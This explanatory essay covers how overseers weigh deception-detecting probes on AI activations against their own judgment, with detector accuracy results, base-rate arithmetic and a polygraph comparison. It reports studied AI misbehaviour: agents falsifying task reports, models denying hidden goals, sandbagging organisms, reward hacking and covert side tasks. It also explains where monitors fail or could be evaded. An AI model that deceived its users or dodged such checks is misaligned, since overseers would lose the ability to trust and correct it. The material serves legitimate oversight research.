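# How human overseers should combine imperfect internal-state detectors with their own judgment

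## What an internal-state detector reports and what the overseer must decide

An internal-state detector is a classifier that reads the numbers inside an AI model while the model works and outputs a score for some property, such as deception. The reason to build one is that a competent lie reads like an honest answer, so the model's words may not show whether it is lying. The overseer is the person or team that decides what to do about the model's behaviour. Their evidence is the detector's score and whatever they can learn from the transcript, which records the requests the model received, the reasoning and replies it wrote, and the actions it took. Sometimes the score and the transcript disagree, and the overseer has to decide whether to let the model carry on, stop it, or look further.

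Radar operators, radiologists and parole boards have long faced the same problem of weighing an instrument or a formula against their own judgment. The research on how they do it is older and much larger than the corresponding research on AI models.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. The most common internal-state detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations.

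Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a method that the safety company Apollo Research had used earlier. They wrote two versions of a short exchange around each of 306 true statements. The instructions describe an honest assistant in one version and a deceptive one in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the reply begins the same way ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"). It stops five words short of the full statement, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. Because the words of the reply are identical, any difference in the activations over them must come from the instructions. They kept only the activations at the reply, 7 tokens out of 56 in the Pluto example, because the instructions contain the word "honest" or "deceptive" and a classifier with access to them could have learned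 just to spot that word.

Each token's activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fitting a probe means finding a direction in that space that separates the honest points from the deceptive ones. The quickest way is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression, which is more common, finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Either way, the score for a new token is a weighted sum of its activations, and a high score means the token lies towards the deceptive side.

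To give the overseer one score for a whole transcript, a detector has to pool the scores of its tokens. Bajwa and Poesio compared taking the last token, averaging all of them, and learning which tokens to weight. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, used the highest token score. The choice matters most for long transcripts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, moved towards maximums because an average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. But with a maximum, a longer text has more chances for one token to score high by accident.

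The amount of training data a probe needs varies widely. Anthropic built a working detector from a single pair of examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no. It ran the detector on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. By contrast, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts for *Telling FIBS*. Their largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

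Some newer tools return text rather than the number a probe returns. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rewarding descriptions that allowed a close match. The descriptions can be wrong, and some mention details that appear nowhere in the transcript. They are also slow to produce because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The descriptions are therefore better suited to investigating a single case than to screening thousands.

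### Why the score is evidence and not a reading

The procedure that fits a deception detector uses any difference between the two sets of training examples, whether or not that difference is deception. The resulting score may therefore not measure deception as directly as a thermometer measures temperature.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests to expose this. In one, the model gets a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]" is wrong but obeys it. A probe that tracks truth should mark the second reply as the lie, while a probe that tracks obedience will rank the two the wrong way round. Two further tests set truth against how likely the model finds the words, and against the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight previously published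 probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe by the same researchers, which they trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, so better training data can remove at least the confusions that somebody has thought to test for.

A direction can track truth quite well without producing the answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to speak as a European scholar from 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, against a baseline of 3% to 6%, and the probe readings shifted along with the answers. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect shrank by 13% at most. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, and the results cover only linear probes. Still, they are consistent with the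 probe detecting something that accompanies the answer but does little to cause it.

A deception detector also depends on its training labels, and to label an example deceptive, a researcher must already know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that for current models this is hard to determine at best and may have no definite answer. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding automatically, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model instructed to play a liar may just be cooperating with a piece of fiction.

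Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by targeting only knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. The transcript can often establish what the model believes, for instance when a tool has just returned the true figure. This narrower target leaves out intent and statements that are true but misleading, so a low score from such a detector is no reason to rule out a half-truth.

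In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with 95% probability". The weak hope is that it adds something useful to a larger set of tools, even if it detects only a correlate of lying. They conclude that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs" and that the weak hope remains plausible. Combining a detector's score with human judgment only makes sense under the weak hope, because a detector that fulfilled the strong one would leave little for the overseer to judge.

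### What the reviewer has and what the detector has

A reviewer, the overseer who reads a particular case, can follow what the transcript means. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher on task completion. Anyone who checks its report against the earlier tool output can see the deception without access to activations.

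The reviewer also has information about the setting that a probe's single score doesn't include. For example, the reviewer may know that the user asked for a story, or that the false statement was part of a security test the company arranged. The reviewer knows which actions the company permits and roughly how serious a mistake would be. A reviewer who is still unsure can get more evidence by pulling the server logs, asking the user, or running the task again.

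An internal-state detector can pick up differences that may not show in a model's written output. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure and could not be told apart by careful reading, but a probe of the models' internal states separated them almost perfectly.

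Kramár and colleagues also estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same text, because the monitored model has already computed the activations while processing its input. A company can therefore run a probe on every transcript. The probe applies the same weights each time, whereas human reviewers tire and skip material.

There is a limit to how much hidden knowledge one should credit to activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that activations follow deterministically from the model and its input text. For a fixed model, then, an ideal reader with the complete input and unlimited skill would gain nothing from the activations. Human reviewers are far from ideal, so a probe can still help them. In the case of the two denials, training made the models different in ways the transcript does not show.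 However, because the detector and the reviewer often work from the same text, a scenario that misleads one may well mislead the other.

### The four outcomes, with an invented example

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month, of which 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. The company runs a detector on every transcript and flags those that score above a threshold. Each transcript then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is deceptive and whether it was flagged.

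| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Hits: about 37 | Misses: about 63 | 100 |
| Honest | False alarms: about 999 | Correct rejections: about 98,901 | 99,900 |

The hit rate is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector flags, here 37 out of 100, or 37%. It is also called the true-positive rate, sensitivity or recall. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of honest transcripts that the detector flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Together, the two rates are the detector's operating point, and lowering the threshold raises both. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all transcripts that are deceptive. The ratio of false alarms to hits does depend on the base rate, and here it is 27 to 1.

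Two other measures describe the detector without reference to any threshold. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in units of their spread:

d′ = (average deceptive score − average honest score) / standard deviation

The company's detector has a d′ of 2. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If both groups of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A d′ of 2 then gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

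The 37% follows from the same assumption. To flag only 1% of honest transcripts, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. The deceptive average is 2 standard deviations above the honest one, so the threshold is 0.33 standard deviations above the deceptive average, and about 37% of deceptive scores are higher than that. An AUROC of 0.92 sounds better than catching 37% of the lies, but both figures are correct. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would raise more alarms than the company could handle.

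All of these numbers are invented, and the equal bell curves are a simplification. Published AUROCs for real detectors range from near chance to above 0.98, depending on the test, and real scores may not form such neat curves. Gao tested a probe for predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was also 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

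Part of that gap arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but applied the 5% limit to cases of ten attempts each, reasoning that the burden of false alarms should be counted per task. If a detector checks an honest transcript n times, each check has a false-alarm rate of p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and ten checks, that is about 40%. The agent runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded averaged 16 turns. Under the same assumption, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The 1% rate in the invented company is per transcript, after pooling.

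### Who decides

A score and a threshold do not yet make a decision, and organisations can divide the work between rule and person in three ways.

A mechanical rule, meaning a fixed formula that turns the evidence into an action, can decide without anyone's discretion. Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Google's Gemini models that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. They also tested a more elaborate rule with two thresholds, which still involves no person. Low scores pass, high scores count as attacks, and a language model judges the cases in between.

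Alternatively, a person can decide, using the detector's output as advice. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is close to this. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system examines sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. The monitor is a language model that reads the agents' tool use and written reasoning, so it is not an internal-state detector, but the division of labour would be the same with a probe in its place. The monitor selects which sessions the reviewers see, so part of the decision is still made by rule.

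The third possibility is that the rule decides unless a person overrides it. In the invented company, each of the 1,036 monthly alarms might suspend an agent automatically, and a reviewer could lift the suspension by recording a reason. A person can have the last word here, just as when the score is only advice, but the results differ when the reviewer is unsure, busy, or never opens the file. In those cases the agent keeps running if the score is only advice, whereas under an override rule it stays suspended until someone makes a case for releasing it. A reviewer can also override in the other direction, by suspending an agent that the detector passed. That requires someone to read unflagged transcripts, and the company has 98,964 of those a month, including the 63 deceptions the detector missed.

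## How accurate current detectors are

Published results for deception detectors range from almost perfect to worse than guessing. Much of this variation depends on how researchers got the model to deceive. Detectors usually do best when researchers told the model to lie, and often do far worse when they trained it to lie or when it lied without being asked.

### Results on prompted deception

The best-known result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. In three separate scenarios, the model traded on an insider tip and concealed it, underperformed on purpose in a safety evaluation, and played a dishonest car salesman. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged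 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still thought this was insufficient as a robust defence, and noted that the probe sometimes flagged text that only discussed deception.

At least one of those hit rates was probably too high. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the published 96% on the role-playing test only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each reply and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the pool. With the same probe and the same lies, setting the threshold as described gave a hit rate of 73.2%.

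Probes have since done well on agents. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported tests in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena (700 runs) and BashArena (3,140 runs). Every agent had an ordinary task, and some were also instructed to do a hidden task that the user had not requested. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, marked the step at which each of those agents began the hidden task, and the detectors had to flag the steps from there on. To score each step, the researchers added a question after it, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

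The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 reached by the strongest text monitors, which are language models that read the transcript. But the gap was wide at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model.

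These results don't establish that probes are generally better than monitors that read text. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their written reasoning, which an overseer may well have. Some of the strongest commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure the hit rate. In BashArena, where long runs produced too many false positives, they switched to a question specifically about "a hidden side task". An overseer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can't tailor the question that way.

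FAR.AI, the research organisation behind this work, followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of agent scenarios from several domains for training and testing probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that most of their training data comes from simple or artificial settings, and *SynthDeception* addresses this.

Other probes are designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task through a shortcut such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they work well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in favorable results. The headline findings also don't include a hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate, so they are hard to compare with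 the results above.

To show that its signal concerns cheating, Goodfire looked up the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, which suggests the signal is related to gaming a measure. But the same evidence suggests that the probe may fire when a text only discusses cheating, as the probe in the 2025 study sometimes did.

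### Hit rates at a strict threshold

A company with few reviewers can only use strict thresholds. Zhang and colleagues measured probes' hit rates at such thresholds on 332 runs by Gemini agents doing everyday tasks. The main probe looked for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts. A combined detector also looked for concealment and evasive wording.

| | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
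|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% tripled the number of falsifications caught, from 7 to 21 out of 37. With so few cases, both hit rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 9% to 34% at the 1% false-alarm rate and about 41% to 71% at the 2% rate.

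If the scores had followed the equal bell curves of the invented example, an AUROC of 0.979 would have meant a hit rate of about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The measured hit rate was 19%. A hit rate estimated from a published AUROC with the textbook formula could therefore be badly wrong.

In the table, the hit rates count whole runs and the false-alarm rates count single turns, so the share of honest runs with an alarm could be higher than the column headings suggest. But if the AUROC of 0.979 refers to whole runs, at most about 3% of honest runs had an alarm at the strictest threshold, because each one that did outranks the 30 falsifications that the probe missed there. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of honest runs would have had one. The false alarms therefore probably clustered in a few runs, which helps a reviewer who handles cases run by run.

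This experiment provides limited evidence about internal states because the researchers had no access to Gemini's activations. Instead, they replayed the transcripts through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. Such a probe is in effect an inexpensive text classifier. It can pick up only what is in the transcripts, not anything Gemini computed but did not write.

An overseer's results may not match the published ones because the honest cases differ, the deception is of a different kind, or the labels behind the published figure are wrong.

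### Different honest cases

A detector's false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of honest cases it was measured on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used ordinary chat unrelated to deception, but an overseer's honest cases may include fiction, negotiation exercises and authorised security tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

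The 2025 figures show signs of this problem. If the scores for honest and deceptive replies formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would correspond to a hit rate of only about 56% at a 1% false-alarm rate, yet the reported hit rates were all 95% or more. The faulty threshold may explain part of the gap, and the real scores may not form bell curves. Another likely reason is that the two measures used different honest replies. The AUROC compared deceptive replies with honest ones from the same tests, while the threshold for the hit rates was set using ordinary chat, which is easier to tell apart from deception.

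Researchers sometimes also remove the cases that would be hardest to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which such models are known to make false statements. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. But a language model had rated every answer for deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the test included only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Reviewers also have to judge the answers in between.

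This is the easiest of the three problems to fix. The company can run the detector on a sample of its own traffic, check by hand that the sample is honest, and use that sample to set the threshold.

### Different kinds of deception

Cooney and colleagues made the most careful comparison of prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, they asked 31 open-weight models trivia questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, which are a model's adjustable numbers. The researchers counted a question only if the model answered it correctly under neutral instructions, which is decent evidence that it knew the truth. They used 64 instructions of each type, and half of the lying ones told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

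They compared four detectors:

- a probe built to the 2025 recipe, here called the Apollo probe after the company that developed it;
- a new "did you lie?" probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no;
- a classifier that asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and uses how strongly the model leans towards each answer;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning but without the instructions.

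The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest cases it correctly passes. Guessing gives 0.5. On the prompted lies, the median across models was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.81 for the unrelated questions. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because a common worry had been that they would do worse.

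The judge scored 0.95 or higher on most recent models. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe scored 0.84. A probe therefore seems to add most when there is no reasoning to read.

For the trained lies, the team built 13 "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. They wrote a description of a hidden behaviour, collected a model's answers when given that description, and trained the model on those answers with the description removed. One organism makes deliberate mistakes in maths problems posed in English. Another assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

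Such a denial is a lie only if the model still holds the belief. The team therefore kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the beliefs carried over to new situations. The better of the two models used for the gender organisms acted on its trained belief in 78% of new cases, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

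Every detector apart from the judge did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies by the same underlying models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

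The Apollo probe's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1) fell from 70 percentage points to 4, so it flagged lies hardly more often than honest answers. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies somewhat higher than honest answers, but the threshold, which was set using ordinary instruction-following replies, was poorly placed to separate the two.

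The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This overstates its ability, because the team selected lies that were visible in the written reasoning, which the judge reads. A model that didn't write down its secret would be harder to catch.

A follow-up test examined whether the fall in scores came from the style of lie or from the training. The team instructed an ordinary model to behave like the gender organisms. The Apollo probe was again at chance, so it fails on this style of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training caused the fall in its score.

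Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven types of organism from the same collection, plus one of their own. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight and about 0.82 for the two gender organisms. This shows that the earlier failures were at least partly due to the particular probes used. However, each of the new probes had the advantage of being trained on its own organism's activations. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it was truthful and compares how likely it is to answer yes or no, had about the same median AUROC as the probe (0.913 against 0.908).

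Their own model organism showed how narrow such a success can be. It secretly steers enterprise customers towards one cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its lies when it denied this goal to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% when it gave free users the same denial. Flagging cases at random at the same rate would have caught as many. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal. Even then, an overseer would be no safer, because the same model would still mislead enterprise customers.

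Lies that no one requested, which are presumably the ones an overseer cares about most, may be even harder to detect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, split the deceptive replies of two Llama models by whether the researchers had inserted an instruction to deceive. Their detector separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but could barely distinguish the spontaneous ones. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger were spontaneous, so a single score for the whole test would have hidden this failure.

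One response is to use different detectors for different types of deception instead of a universal one. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in their performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. They then tried instructions that targeted specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. On ten datasets from the small model Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best-matched probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

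That last number is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing its test results. An overseer would have to choose beforehand, which requires knowing what kind of deception to expect. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception often helps when the type is known in advance. They also trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, and nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. A near-perfect score on data from the same source as the training set is therefore easy to get and is little evidence of how well a probe will work on new cases.

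### Scores below 0.5

In some tests, detectors have done worse than guessing. On one of the ten datasets, where models under pressure contradict facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so honest replies tended to get higher deception scores than lies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported after a lie-detection contest that all five linear probes it had tested ranked cases in the wrong order on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

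Probes can also become less accurate after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2026 that the mean AUROC of probes on new domains fell to 0.376 across four models, even though the training had not targeted the probes. A natural reading is that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped keeping track of it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives another possible explanation. In a simple game, the model's instructions contain a secret, either 0 or 1, and it is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same there, so a probe that tracks either one would fit the training data. If the probe has learned to track the answer, it will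 be wrong about the truth every time the model lies to a rival.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma model until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. An overseer who compared the first probe's reading with the model's answer would have found that they agreed and missed the lie. Reversing the probe's score would not fix this, because the probe is right about conversations with allies.

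The experiment proves less about the earlier failures, which Jayabahu did not reproduce and does not claim have this cause. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the game states the secret in the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting that copy. The result does establish that a score below 0.5 is not enough to conclude that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

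### Uncertain labels

Wrong labels distort a detector's measured accuracy as well as its training. If a tenth of the "lies" in a test are honest mistakes, a perfect detector will appear to have a hit rate of 90%. Labeling errors in the honest group matter even more at strict thresholds. If 1% of the supposedly honest cases are lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a 1% false-alarm rate.

Errors of this size are common. One part of Liars' Bench, a public benchmark, counts a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous science correctly when the wording is neutral but incorrectly when the wording suggests harm. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answers marked as correct. Its results differed from the marked answers in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest cases. The checker also makes mistakes, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error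 rate in the underlying questions.

Other tests use a language model to decide what counts as deception. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the Gemini runs, with three votes for each. This works reasonably well for falsification, where the judge can compare a claim with the record of what happened, but it's less convincing for evasive wording. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models, but its description of reward hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution, which some overseers would not call cheating.

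Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a common subject of lie-detection studies, whether it had a hidden objective. It answered yes, although nobody had given it one.

The hardest disputes are about what the model believes. The later probes did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they showed the model an example of the behaviour, which fits their view. But they had kept only denials that a monitor had marked as lies based on the model's own reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had seen the same organisms reason about underperforming on nearly all new problems. The dispute may be impossible to settle at present. However, if researchers can explain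 away a detector's misses by revising the labels, its measured accuracy will tend to rise whether or not the revisions are correct.

Cooney and colleagues point out another bias in these tests. Researchers can include a lie in a test only if they can show that it is a lie, which requires a method that already detects it. The tests therefore exclude lies that no method can detect, so published hit rates probably overstate how well detectors perform on deception in general. The tests also don't cover the possibility that training a model against a detector produces a model that evades it.

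### What moderate accuracy means in practice

For an overseer, "moderate accuracy" is best read as a range of hit rates at a tolerable false-alarm rate. When the deception resembles the detector's training examples, the more trustworthy measurements show detectors catching between about a fifth of cases (the agents' falsifications) and about three quarters (the corrected role-playing result) at a false-alarm rate of around 1%. Some results are higher, mostly where the detector had training data from the model being tested. When the deception is unfamiliar, the hit rate can fall to the false-alarm rate, and an alarm then carries no information. An AUROC of 0.75, typical of the better probes on trained lies, would give a hit rate below 10% at 1% false alarms, even if the scores for honest and deceptive responses followed bell curves of equal width.

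A company can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate well on its own traffic, because honest transcripts are plentiful, and it can correct the threshold when the traffic changes. It will rarely have enough confirmed deceptions by its own model to estimate the hit rate, and those it has will be only the ones somebody caught. It therefore has to rely on tests like these for the hit rate, and it would be prudent to use a low estimate.

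## What an alarm means when deception is rare

Of the 1,036 alarms that the invented company's detector raises each month, only 37 are true. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore about 3.6%. A reviewer who knows only that a transcript was flagged should expect that the model was honest.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N transcripts, N × p are deceptive, and the detector flags N × p × h of those. It also flags N × (1 − p) × f of the honest ones. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones removes N:

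true alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × h / f

The left side is the odds that a flagged transcript is deceptive. On the right, p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, meaning the odds of deception before anyone looks at the detector. The other term, h / f, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an alarm is if the transcript is deceptive than if it is honest. In words:

odds after the alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

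For the company, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 37% / 1%, or about 37. After an alarm the odds are 37 to 999, or roughly 1 to 27, which is the same 3.6% probability as before.

An alarm that multiplies the odds of deception by 37 is strong evidence, but the odds are still low because they started so low. To bring them up to even, a reviewer would need to find evidence that the detector had not already picked up and that is 27 times as likely to appear in a deceptive transcript as in an honest one.

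With the same detector and the same 100,000 transcripts, other base rates give very different results:

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of deception if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 370 | 990 | 27% | 1 in 157 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 | 999 | 3.6% | 1 in 1,571 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | about 1,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 15,714 |

### What silence is worth

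The last column follows from the same rule, because the absence of an alarm is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − h) / (1 − f), here 0.63 / 0.99, or about 0.64. Without an alarm, the chance that a transcript is deceptive falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,571. The low base rate already made deception unlikely, so the absence of an alarm adds little reassurance.

Silence is also weak evidence of honesty when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose a reviewer has read a transcript and thinks it equally likely to be deceptive or honest. An alarm would raise the chance of deception to 97%, but silence would lower it only to 39%. When false alarms are this rare, the likelihood ratio of silence is close to the miss rate, 1 − h. This detector misses 63% of deceptions, so its silence cuts the odds of deception by only a little more than a third. Lowering the alarm threshold would make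 silence more informative but cause more false alarms.

Even this modest reassurance disappears if the deception is unfamiliar and the detector's hit rate falls to its false-alarm rate. The detector is then equally likely to stay silent whether or not the model is being deceptive (a likelihood ratio of 1).

### When a valid detector makes more errors than none

If the company treated every alarm as proof of deception, it would make 1,062 errors a month, with 999 false alarms and 63 misses. If it had no detector and assumed that every transcript was honest, it would make 100.

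In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) raised this problem for the tests clinical psychologists used to classify patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They also complained that published work on such tests almost never reported base rates, which made it hard or impossible to judge whether most of the tests met this standard.

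Acting on alarms removes one error for every hit and adds one for every false alarm, so it reduces total errors only if hits outnumber false alarms, meaning the positive predictive value is above one half. For a detector with a likelihood ratio of 37, this requires a base rate of deception above 1 in 38, or about 2.6%.

A detector that fails this test can still be well worth having. Passing every transcript as honest is correct 99.9% of the time but catches no deception. A count of errors treats a missed deception and a false alarm as equally bad, but if a miss is more than 27 times as bad for the company, acting on the alarms is better than passing everything. Reviewers can also use the alarms to choose which transcripts to read. If they recognise deception when they see it, they will find 37 cases in the 1,036 flagged transcripts. They would have to read about 37,000 transcripts picked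 at random to find as many.

### The polygraph review

The closest human precedent is using polygraphs to look for spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, who then infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, especially on security screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

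The polygraph has the same basic weakness as a probe. It measures something that often accompanies lying, rather than lying itself. Fear of being disbelieved affects the readings, and honest people feel it too. The review drew on 57 accuracy studies, all of tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The committee concluded that for people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in the field, because laboratory tests varied less than real ones and field studies often had no independent way to establish who had lied.

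To show what screening would involve, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is on the same scale as AUROC and higher than it thought polygraphs could achieve. It then worked out the results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
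| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

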